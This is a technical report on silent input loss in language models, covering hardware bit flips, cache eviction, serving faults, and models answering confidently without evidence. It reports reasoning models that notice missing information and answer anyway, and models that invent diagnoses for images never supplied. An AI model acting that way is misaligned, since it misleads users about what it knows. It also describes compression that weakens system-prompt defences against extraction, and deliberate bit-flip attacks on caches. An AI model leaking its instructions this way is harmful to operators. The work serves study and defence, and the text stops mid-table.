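A language model has many layers, and most of them compute two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To write the next token, the model computes another list, the query, and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. The comparison gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model then combines the values according to these weights:

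output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

If the doctor asks about penicillin, the tokens that record the patient's reaction should get large weights somewhere in the model. Software keeps the keys and values in memory, in a store called the key-value cache, because recomputing them for every new token would be slow (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025, *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*).

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how a model uses its cache. In a stage called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, fills the cache and produces the first token of its answer. It then writes the remaining tokens one at a time from the cache, without processing the prompt again. If a number in the cache is wrong, the model continues as though the prompt had been slightly different.

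### Processors that return wrong values

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong value without reporting an error. Two reports from 2021 brought the problem to wide attention. One of them, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021), describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which files went missing from a database. A program calculated each file's size before unpacking it and skipped any file whose size came out as zero. Engineers traced the fault to one core, a processing unit within a chip. The core correctly computed 1.1⁵² as 142 (rounded down) but always computed 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The machine's logs showed no fault. Tests on hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of defective processors.

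*Cores that don't count*, a Google paper by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), called such units "mercurial cores". According to a set of reading notes on the paper, both companies were finding a few of them per several thousand machines.

The chips that run AI models can also corrupt data silently. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the kind of random bit flips that cosmic rays cause. It doesn't give a time period for either figure.

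Most measurements of real faults come from training, when an error can damage the model itself. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports effects ranging from harmless numerical noise to lasting changes in the model's parameters. According to *Silent data corruption*, a page of technical notes, Meta recorded six silent corruptions in 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, and Google reported one every week or two. These counts include only detected corruptions.

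*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The GPUs' memory had error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair flipped bits. The codes did not detect these errors because they arose in the arithmetic, after the data had left memory.

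During inference, when a finished model answers users, a defective chip affects only the requests it handles. Meta warns that such a chip can still affect thousands of users, but doesn't say how often this happens. Most of the evidence on inference comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately cause the errors.

### One flipped bit

Many models store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the number's rough size, and seven mantissa bits that set the finer detail. The table shows how flipping one bit changes 0.75.

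| Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.7539 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Even a fairly large error may leave the answer unchanged. If the model always picks the most likely next token, the output changes only when the error makes a different token the most likely. But that token can then alter everything after it.

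Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often a flipped bit makes an answer wrong. They used the model server vLLM, which keeps one cached copy of a prompt's opening when many requests share it. An error in that copy can therefore affect every request that begins with the same operator instructions. They flipped single bits at 30 random positions in such a copy and compared answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after. The table covers only flips of the highest mantissa bit, on questions the model answered correctly without the fault.

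| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A program can be written in many correct ways, whereas a trivia answer is so short that changing it often changes the facts it states. Flipping the sign bit gave almost the same results. Many of the changes are no larger than normal variation, because grouping the requests differently, with no fault, changed 11% of the programming answers. This regrouping made none of the programming answers wrong, but it made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flipped bit.

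The harmed trivia answers were all to questions that the model sometimes got wrong when it answered them repeatedly without a fault, which were about 11% of the questions. To a user, the harm would look like an ordinary mistake. In another test, the shared instructions told the model to decline requests for medical advice. With 11 of the 30 flips, it refused but then made a medical claim, for instance that redness can indicate an infection needing treatment. This happened on only two of the 89 requests.

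Flipping the highest exponent bit made the responses incoherent at two of the three positions tested, which a user would notice. Smaller numerical errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

The study was about an attacker who deliberately flips bits in memory, but an accidental flip of the same bit would do the same damage. Real defects are more varied, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a detailed simulation of faults inside a GPU, found that most of the resulting bit errors involved more than one bit. Huang and colleagues injected faults into three open models on 13 tasks and found that errors during prefill and the first token did more harm than later ones. Faults can also hit the model's parameters instead of the cache, which may cause incoherent text, a drift in meaning or an abrupt failure, according to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026).

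### Deleting cache entries to save memory

Software sometimes deletes parts of the cache deliberately to free memory. Llama 3 8B stores 1,024 numbers for each key and 1,024 for each value, at 2 bytes per number, in each of its 32 layers. That comes to 131,072 bytes per token, so the clinic's 32,000-token record would take up about 4.2 GB. Deleting half the entries would free 2.1 GB for other requests.

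Deleting entries, called eviction, resembles truncation, except that the model has already processed the text. Some information about a deleted token may survive in the entries of later tokens, but the model can no longer use the token's own key and value. The deleted tokens still appear in a log of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained a task and a defence, which told the model to refuse if anyone asked about its instructions. The researchers deleted entries only from the system prompt and varied the compression ratio:

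r = deleted entries / total entries.

The researchers tested ratios from 0 to 0.9. When the defence came before the task, the models generally still did the task well even at high ratios, but became much more likely to reveal their instructions on request. At very high ratios they revealed less again, because too little of the instructions was left to repeat. When the defence came last, task performance fell quickly.

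The order of the instructions matters because some methods keep more of the recent text. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. If a 200-token prompt has an 80-token defence followed by a 120-token task, and r is 0.5, StreamingLLM keeps 4 tokens of the defence (5%) and 96 of the task (80%).

Chen and colleagues' remedy, fair eviction, keeps the same share of each instruction, about half in this example. They measured the benefit by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the mean improvement for ratios from 0.4 to 0.7.

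| Method | Entries it keeps | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few and the most recent | 0.220 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | Those to which the last few tokens give most weight | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | Those to which the last token gives most weight | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | Those to which later tokens give most weight | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | Those whose keys have the smallest magnitude | 0.024 | 0.014 |

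Only StreamingLLM and SnapKV improved by clearly more than the reported spread on both models. K-Norm already treated the two instructions fairly equally, but it often deleted the wrong words from each, which equal shares can't fix. Protecting the defence's key phrase from deletion also helped, but it requires someone to choose the phrase.

The experiment used two small models and prompts compressed in advance, so instructions could stop working at a very different point in other systems. It still shows that a test of overall task performance can miss the loss of a particular instruction, much as the compaction benchmarks missed the loss of rules about conduct.

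### Three faults at Anthropic

Serving software can also degrade answers even when every chip works correctly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025, several months before the Claude Code fault.

| Fault | What went wrong | Part affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens | Input handling |
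| Server misconfiguration | Unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer, sometimes got high probabilities | Output only |
| Compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Output only |

The routing error began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

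Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers or report that any text was missing from the prompts. But of the three faults, only the routing error could have changed how the model processed its input. The other two affected the choice of tokens for the answer, but each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a badly chosen one can affect the rest of the answer.

Anthropic had already found a problem involving the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, in December 2024. Its software sometimes dropped the most likely token because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it believed it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a different bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. This bug appeared only with certain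 model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and turning debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic switched to an exact method that was slightly slower.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its tests hadn't shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

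These figures can't show whether hardware faults are more or less common than lost text. Anthropic counted requests and Meta counted faults per device, and a defective device doesn't give a wrong result every time. When Zheng and colleagues reran the calculations that had exposed their defective GPUs, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million runs. Checking for cut text first still makes sense when investigating a bad answer, because a length limit cuts every input that exceeds it and the check is easy.

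### Detecting these faults

The most direct check is to do a calculation twice and compare the results, which roughly doubles the computation. The second run should use a different chip, since Facebook's faulty core gave the same wrong answer every time. For inference, Huang and colleagues suggest generating only the first token twice, which takes less computation. *TrainSDC* (2026) recomputes part of each training step. It detected 71% of the faults injected into one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It detected just over 40% of faults that changed only ten numbers.

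Comparing runs also requires healthy chips to produce identical results, but they normally don't because the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Zheng and colleagues fixed that order with no measurable slowdown in training, which let them compare short fingerprints of the results. Comparing fingerprints only where chips exchange data added 4.3% to the running time, while comparing them after every operation added 683.9%. ByteDance therefore starts with a coarse comparison that adds 3% overhead and examines only the suspicious group of chips in detail.

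A known-answer test runs a calculation whose correct result is known. Meta runs these tests during maintenance, which covers all its machines every 45 to 60 days, and shorter ones alongside normal work, which cover all the machines within days. The tests take little computing time but miss many faults. At ByteDance, standard tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs because many faults appear only with particular operations and data. For example, Facebook's faulty core would have passed a test that used 1.1⁵².

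Checksums can test the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (5, 6). The correct result is (17, 39), whose entries add up to 56. The matrix's column sums are 4 and 6, and multiplying these by the same vector also gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If the chip returns (17, 38), the total is 55 and the software detects the error.

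For two n × n matrices, one such check adds roughly 1/n to the number of multiplications, or 0.02% when n is 4,096. The total overhead is higher because the chip must also compute and compare the sums. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of computing on encrypted data, describes this method as having far lower overhead than hardware protection alone. But because of rounding, the two totals rarely match exactly in practice, so the software has to allow a small difference, and small errors can pass. The check also can't detect numbers that were already wrong when the multiplication began.

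A flipped bit in the cache can alter the input. Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached blocks rather than relying on the answers, since the wrong answers look like ordinary errors. vLLM never rewrites a full block, so the software can compute a checksum when it fills one and compare it before reusing the block. Error-correcting memory would repair most single flips, but some cloud providers leave it off by default to save memory and time.

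Arithmetic checks won't detect an evicted instruction or a misrouted request, because the chips still execute the software correctly. Finding those faults requires testing the live service's answers. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run its quality tests continuously on its production systems.

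## Why models answer confidently from incomplete input

When truncation leaves no trace, even a perfect model has no specific reason to doubt its input. But models also answer confidently when the loss is obvious, and sometimes when the input is missing entirely. In some cases they don't detect the gap, while in others they detect it but answer anyway, which needs a different remedy.

### A gap has no tokens

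Attention weights tokens by their keys, as described earlier, so it works only on tokens that are present. If the harness has cut page 52 of the clinic's record, the tokens describing the penicillin reaction have no keys, and the remaining tokens share all the weight. Some of it may go to a line on page 3 that says the patient has no food allergies, and that line could be mistaken for an answer.

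A model can infer a gap from the surrounding text, for example when the page numbers jump from 51 to 53 or a later entry mentions "the reaction described above". But it has to work out what should be there and check that it is missing, which is harder than finding a sentence in the text.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easy version of this task. Models received an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to identify the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and a short program could have solved every task.

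The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed lines that really were missing) with recall R (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, six of which are actually missing, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. The 14 models' average F1 scores ranged from 14.7% for Mixtral 8x7B to 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on. No model scored above 40% on code changes.

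Three of the models also had to find lines from *Harry Potter* that the researchers had inserted into the poems and code changes. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Fu and colleagues report an average drop of 56.9% when models had to find missing lines instead of inserted ones. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters because a real loss may be a single line.

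Marking each gap with the words "missing line" helped a lot. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, without and with the marker.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 | 66.9 → 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 | 35.5 → 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 | 40.2 → 62.1 |

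Fu and colleagues suggest that the marker helps because it gives attention something to act on. That is plausible, but the marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would make the task easier for any reader. Either way, the marker helps, and a harness that cuts a text can easily insert one because it can record where it made the cut. A scanner that skips a handwritten note can't do this, because it has no record of the note.

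The test was much easier than real use in one respect, because the models had the original to compare with, whereas the clinic's model has only the delivered input.

### Newer models and missing items

The AbsenceBench scores are dated because they come from models of early 2025. The project's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists those models at the top. Wizwand's results page, *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists a method from May 2026 that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an even older model, apparently to write code that compares the two texts. The method scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on code changes. The gain on poems and numbers probably comes from the comparison code, since ordinary software does this task well.

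Tests that give the model no original to compare against are a better guide to silent loss. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers, such as the synonyms of a word, from which correct entries had been removed or to which wrong ones had been added. The models readily suggested additions, proposing about 1.1 wrong ones for each list that was already complete. But when two entries were missing, they recovered them only 10 to 15% of the time.

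A frontier model at first seemed much better than small ones at finding missing entries. The researchers then corrected for false alarms:

net detection = D − F,

where D is how often the reviewer corrects a planted error and F is how often it makes the same edit to a correct list. A reviewer that adds a word to every list will sometimes restore a missing one, and subtracting F removes that advantage. For wrong extras, the frontier model's net detection was clearly above zero. For missing entries, it was indistinguishable from zero on lists whose complete contents were certain, and below zero on the synonyms. The stronger model was more willing to add entries but no better at finding the missing ones.

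Models that check clinical notes show the same asymmetry. *One note in three* (2026) reports scores of 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

### Describing images that never arrived

A missing image should be easier to detect than a missing line, because the question refers to an image and the prompt contains none. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) wrote 200 questions on 20 subjects, including medicine, birds and floor plans, and sent them to models without any images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 judged the answers, and the researchers counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

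Every frontier model the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to 90–100%.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a non-existent crowd and reported an acute stroke on a non-existent brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

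Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, such as chest X-rays and photographs of moles, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. These included heart attacks and melanoma, which would call for urgent follow-up. The model didn't reliably fall back on describing a healthy patient, even though most chest X-rays don't show an emergency.

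These prompts falsely stated that one image was attached. This could easily happen in practice if software writes the number of attachments into the prompt and then loses the file. Asadi and colleagues found that chat apps reported a missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but adding this statement to the prompt removed the difference.

Models seem much less likely to invent a diagnosis when the prompt tells them that the image is missing. According to Distractify's *Siddharth Vohra*, a news article about a workshop paper, five models filled in a diagnosis in 617 of 3,000 calls (20.6%) when the prompt claimed that an image was attached and none was. When the prompt said plainly that there was no image, they gave no diagnosis in 19,350 calls. In 114 of the 617 cases, the model wrote in another field of the same response that a diagnosis was impossible, which a program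 that read only the diagnosis field would have missed.

Other tests give different rates. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time, as Hetzscholdt (2026) notes in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*. OpenAI reported only 9% for GPT-5. Anthropic's similar test uses 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the results. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided inventing the missing content 91.8% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 93.8%, so they invented it about 8% and 6% of the time.

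Training has probably reduced the problem, but prompt wording also matters a great deal. GPT-5 did well in OpenAI's test and badly in Asadi and colleagues' test, so a model that does well in one test may still do badly in another application.

### Why models don't ask for the image

During training, a model usually receives an image, a question and the correct answer. If the question alone often suggests the answer, the model can learn to rely on the text and ignore the image. Asadi and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and didn't test it directly.

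*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds that ordinary training never teaches a model how to respond when the evidence is missing, so the model answers as though it had filled in the image from the question. In the paper's comparison, an ordinary model answers whether it receives the right image, a blank one, or a real image of the right kind that isn't the one the question is about. The last case would be especially hard to detect in a clinic. If the harness attaches another patient's chest X-ray, the model receives a valid image and a sensible question, and there may be nothing in either to reveal the mix-up.

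### High scores without the evidence

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks and calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without the images, four frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top. If a fault removed every image from such a test, scores would fall by less than a third on average, and someone might blame the drop on a weaker model.

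Part of this accuracy comes from random guessing. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical images, so guessing gets about half right. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed randomly without them would have a mirage score of 67%. The mirage score doesn't correct for guessing, so it overstates how much the models worked out from the text.

A model can also do better than chance without the images by learning patterns in how people or software wrote the questions. The researchers showed this by training a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The patterns it learned would be useless for a real patient, so the result mainly reveals a flaw in the benchmark rather than a lack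 of skill among radiologists.

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The low score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can't use images, because the procedure keeps only questions the model had just answered wrongly from the text, and their wording tends to mislead it. The researchers say that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models involved.

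GPT-5.1 also did worse in most categories when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. So a benchmark designer who looks for weak questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some of them.

### Detecting a gap and answering anyway

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so it is possible to tell whether a model failed to notice that information was missing or noticed and answered anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on questions that lacked a necessary premise. Frontier models were good at solving complete questions but abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of the incomplete ones.

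The researchers then trained two open models on questions with missing premises, and used another model to judge whether the trained models recognised in their written reasoning that information was missing. If the models abstained only after recognising this, the reported rates imply the following split.

| Model after training | Gap not detected | Detected, but answered anyway | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
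| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 22.2% | 14.2% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |

In both models, more of the remaining failures came from gaps the model didn't detect than from gaps it detected and ignored. In 12 to 14% of cases, the model recognised the problem but answered anyway. The reader may never learn of the problem in these cases, because many products hide or shorten the model's reasoning.

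Gu and colleagues' solution, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to state whether a question is answerable before solving it. If the model judges the question unanswerable, it must say so and stop. After this training, the models abstained in nearly all cases where they had detected a gap. The method can't do much about a gap that leaves no trace, because the model would still judge the question answerable.

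Scoring rules help explain why models answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining never scores higher than a guess. Gu and colleagues give 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete question and 0 for answering it. On a complete question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining −1. Let u be the probability that information is missing, and suppose the model would certainly solve a complete question. The model then earns an average of 1 − u by answering and u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1 by abstaining, so abstaining is better only when u is above 2/3.

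That threshold seems too high for a question about a drug allergy. If answering an incomplete question lost 5 points, the average score for answering would be 1 − 6u, and the model should abstain whenever u is above 1/4. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't know for every user. Hetzscholdt argues that developers also have a commercial reason to favour answers, because users notice and complain about refusals, while an invented answer looks like success.

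Gu and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that models should decline to answer, as evidence that intensive reasoning training can make models worse at abstaining. This fits the scoring argument, since such training mostly rewards correct solutions to solvable problems.

### When models repair damaged input

A model that declined every imperfect input would be useless. If OCR turns "penicillin" into "peniciilin", a model will usually still understand the word, and a doctor would want it to. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied such repairs in five open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted or replaced words, scrambled the letters inside words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. They left the answer options intact, and in reading tasks they also protected the words that contained the answer. Deleting and replacing words did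 the most harm, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least.

To find where repair happens, the researchers ran a damaged prompt, replaced some of the model's internal activations with those from the undamaged version, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. In early layers, replacing activations at the damaged words had the largest effect. In later layers, replacing them at the undamaged words had more effect, and by the end nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model produces its answer. The researchers found the same pattern in small models they had trained only on undamaged number sequences, so some ability to repair input arises without special training.

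They also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from the first layer's numbers whether the model was about to fail. Its mean ROC-AUC was 0.78, so if one prompt leads to a wrong answer and another to a right one, the probe gives the first a higher risk score about 78% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

An operator could use the probe to select prompts for checking before the model writes anything. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught 16.4 to 33.4% of all failures, and 57.6 to 76.6% of the flagged prompts failed. This is clearly better than picking prompts at random, but about two-thirds or more of failures would go unflagged. The test also mixed lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the probe may partly have measured the amount of damage. The probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent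 a model from a provider usually don't have.

Another probe distinguished damaged from undamaged prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. The model's internal numbers therefore contain evidence of the damage, even when its answer doesn't mention it. But deleted words and scrambled letters leave broken text. A record cut off neatly after page 48 is still ordinary text, so there is little reason to expect a probe to detect the cut as well.

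Repairing corrupted input becomes risky when the model replaces lost information with whatever is most common. Suppose a scanner drops the number from "take _ tablets daily", and 95% of such records say "one". A model that fills in "one" will be right 95% of the time, but all its errors will affect patients with an unusual dose, for whom checking the record matters most. The clinic would see high accuracy and have no reason to inspect the scanner.

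Training can improve a model's ability to repair damaged input. Garg and Beck trained one of their number-sequence models further on inputs in which half of the numbers were damaged. The model could then get half its answers right with 90% of the numbers damaged, up from 40%, while its accuracy on clean input barely changed. Such training helps when the remaining text determines the answer, as in a regular number sequence. If a dose is stated only once and that text is damaged, the training would mainly make the model's guess more fluent.

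A model that is good at repairing damaged input may also be bad at declining to answer. FailSafeQA, a 2025 test of how well models answer questions about long financial documents, included damaged, irrelevant and empty files. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most robust of the models tested, but it fabricated information in 41% of the cases that tested for fabrication.

### Text that arrives but goes unused

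A model sometimes answers as though part of its input were missing even when all of it was delivered, so a check on the delivered input would not catch the problem.

Garg and Beck cite a 2024 study in which Liu and colleagues found that models did worse when the evidence was in the middle of a long input. In 2025, the company Chroma tested 18 models for its report *Context Rot* and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. These were older models, and the strongest ones have since improved. In Arjmandi's truncation tests, removing only irrelevant text clearly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Sonnet evidently failed to use some of the evidence in the full text, while GPT-5.5 had little left to gain. Those results apply to texts of up to tens of thousands of tokens, not to the million-token inputs that some models now accept.

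Similar documents can cause the same problem in a short input. Sugue (2026) reports in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* that the AI company Seekr tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Given only the correct statement, Llama answered 95.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen answered 92.5%. Accuracy fell when the input also included statements from other years, because the models sometimes took the answer from the wrong year. Both models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones. In a clinic, a model could similarly take a medication from last year's list instead of this year's.

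To tell whether a model overlooked a passage or never received it, a tester can give it only that passage and ask again. If the passage was in the original input and the answer is now right, the model had the evidence and failed to use it. In that case, a shorter or better organised input may help, but restoring a missing file would not.

### What confidence can reveal

None of these studies directly tests whether a doctor could tell from a model's stated confidence that part of a record is missing, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

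A model's answer and its confidence depend only on the question and the input it receives, so neither can reflect a difference between two records that truncation has made identical.

A well-calibrated model can still answer confidently from incomplete input. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a model receives 1,000 patient records that show no drug allergy. Of these patients, 950 have no allergy, and the other 50 have one that was cut from the record. A model that answers "no allergy" with 95% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on these records but wrong about all 50 patients whose entry was lost.

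Confidence could still help when the loss leaves a trace, but the evidence on missing images isn't encouraging. Asadi and colleagues did not count an answer as a mirage if it expressed any uncertainty, and the mirage rate still exceeded 60%.

Token probabilities are the chances a model assigns to each possible next token, and software can read them without asking the model how sure it is. They are an imperfect measure of doubt about facts. A model may split probability between "no known allergies" and "no recorded allergies" while giving a high probability to the false claim that both make. Gu and colleagues found signs that the probabilities remained spread out around a missing premise after the training they applied. This suggests the probabilities carry some information about a gap the model has detected, but it doesn't show that a low probability reliably indicates lost input.

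Asking the same question several times can expose a guess if the answers vary, as Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses of missing images did. But the wording of a question can make answers fairly consistent even when the image is missing, so consistency doesn't prove that the model had evidence. In Vohra's study, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about a white man's chest X-ray without supplying the image. It gave a collapsed lung as the leading diagnosis in 54 of 100 calls. When they changed "white" to "Black", it gave sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100.

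A more informative test is to ask the question with and without the input and compare the answers. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers that probably didn't depend on the image, because the output alone can't show this. If the answers match, the image may have had no influence, although the text alone may also have been enough to answer correctly. The test is much less useful when only part of the input is missing. If the clinic's record arrives without page 52, removing the other pages may change the answer, but it won't reveal that page 52 was missing.

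## Checking and reporting whether the input was complete

The model's answer may not show that a page was missing, but a program with access to both the source and the delivered input can detect the gap by comparing them. The comparison has to cover the right things and happen at the right point in the pipeline.

### Why every step can succeed and the whole can fail

The general argument comes from network design. *End-to-end Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The first computer's disk may return wrong data, the software at either end may copy the file incorrectly, the network may lose part of it, or a computer may crash halfway through. A network that checks everything it carries protects the file only against the network's own errors, so the copying program needs its own check. The program reads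 the copy back from the second computer's disk and compares its checksum (a short number calculated from the whole content) with the original's. If the two differ, it copies the file again.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at MIT where programmers relied on the network to detect corrupted data. The network verified a checksum as data travelled between gateways, the computers that linked its parts, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied within its memory. Over time this damaged the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

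Checks inside a step are still useful because they help locate a fault and let that step be repeated quickly, but they can't show that the whole path worked. In the clinic's pipeline, the conversion program can finish without an error, the harness can attach the text and the server can accept the prompt, even though page 52 was lost along the way. Similarly, Public Health England's central system loaded every record that reached it, but other records had been lost earlier.

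In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for silent failures in 15 biology databases and tools that an agent could query. They confirmed 91 cases in which a query seemed to succeed but returned an incomplete or otherwise inadequate result, with no indication of the problem. Of these, 52 came from the databases' own programming interfaces and 25 from the wrappers, the code that connects an agent to those interfaces. The most common problem was missing data or fields. The agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated. The researchers tested weaknesses they already suspected, so these numbers don't show how often ordinary queries fail.

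Routine monitoring can miss these losses too. Sehgal and colleagues point out that losing data hardly changes an agent's speed, since two coding agents they measured spent a median of 84% of their time waiting for the model. A half-empty context window also makes it seem that nothing needed cutting. A normal log records what a tool delivered, so it doesn't show data lost before reaching the log.

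### Counts, totals, checksums and markers

A copied file should be identical to the original, so comparing checksums is enough to check it. But an AI pipeline changes much of its input on purpose. The checksum of a scanned image, for example, won't match the checksum of the text made from it. To check a conversion like this, the program has to compare something that the conversion should preserve.

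The simplest check is a record count. The expected number must come from the source, because a count made after truncation includes only the records that remain. Singh and colleagues give the example of a database that holds 10,000 records and returns the first 1,000, which the agent then describes as "the records". Counting the result gives 1,000, so detecting the missing 9,000 requires the database's own total.

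A control total is the sum of a numerical field across all the records. Suppose a patient's blood test gives sodium 139, potassium 4.1, urea 5.2 and creatinine 88. The count is 4 and the total is 236.3, which has no medical meaning but is easy to compare. If creatinine goes missing, the count falls to 3. If a program misreads 88 as 83, the count is still 4, but the total falls to 231.3. If the potassium and urea values are swapped, neither the count nor the total changes, so both checks pass.

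A checksum that depends on the order of the text would detect that exchange. It would also change if a program added a harmless space, so it suits only steps that should leave the text unchanged, such as copying converted text into the prompt. Markers are less strict. A page marker is a label on each page, and an end marker is a fixed phrase after the last item.

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
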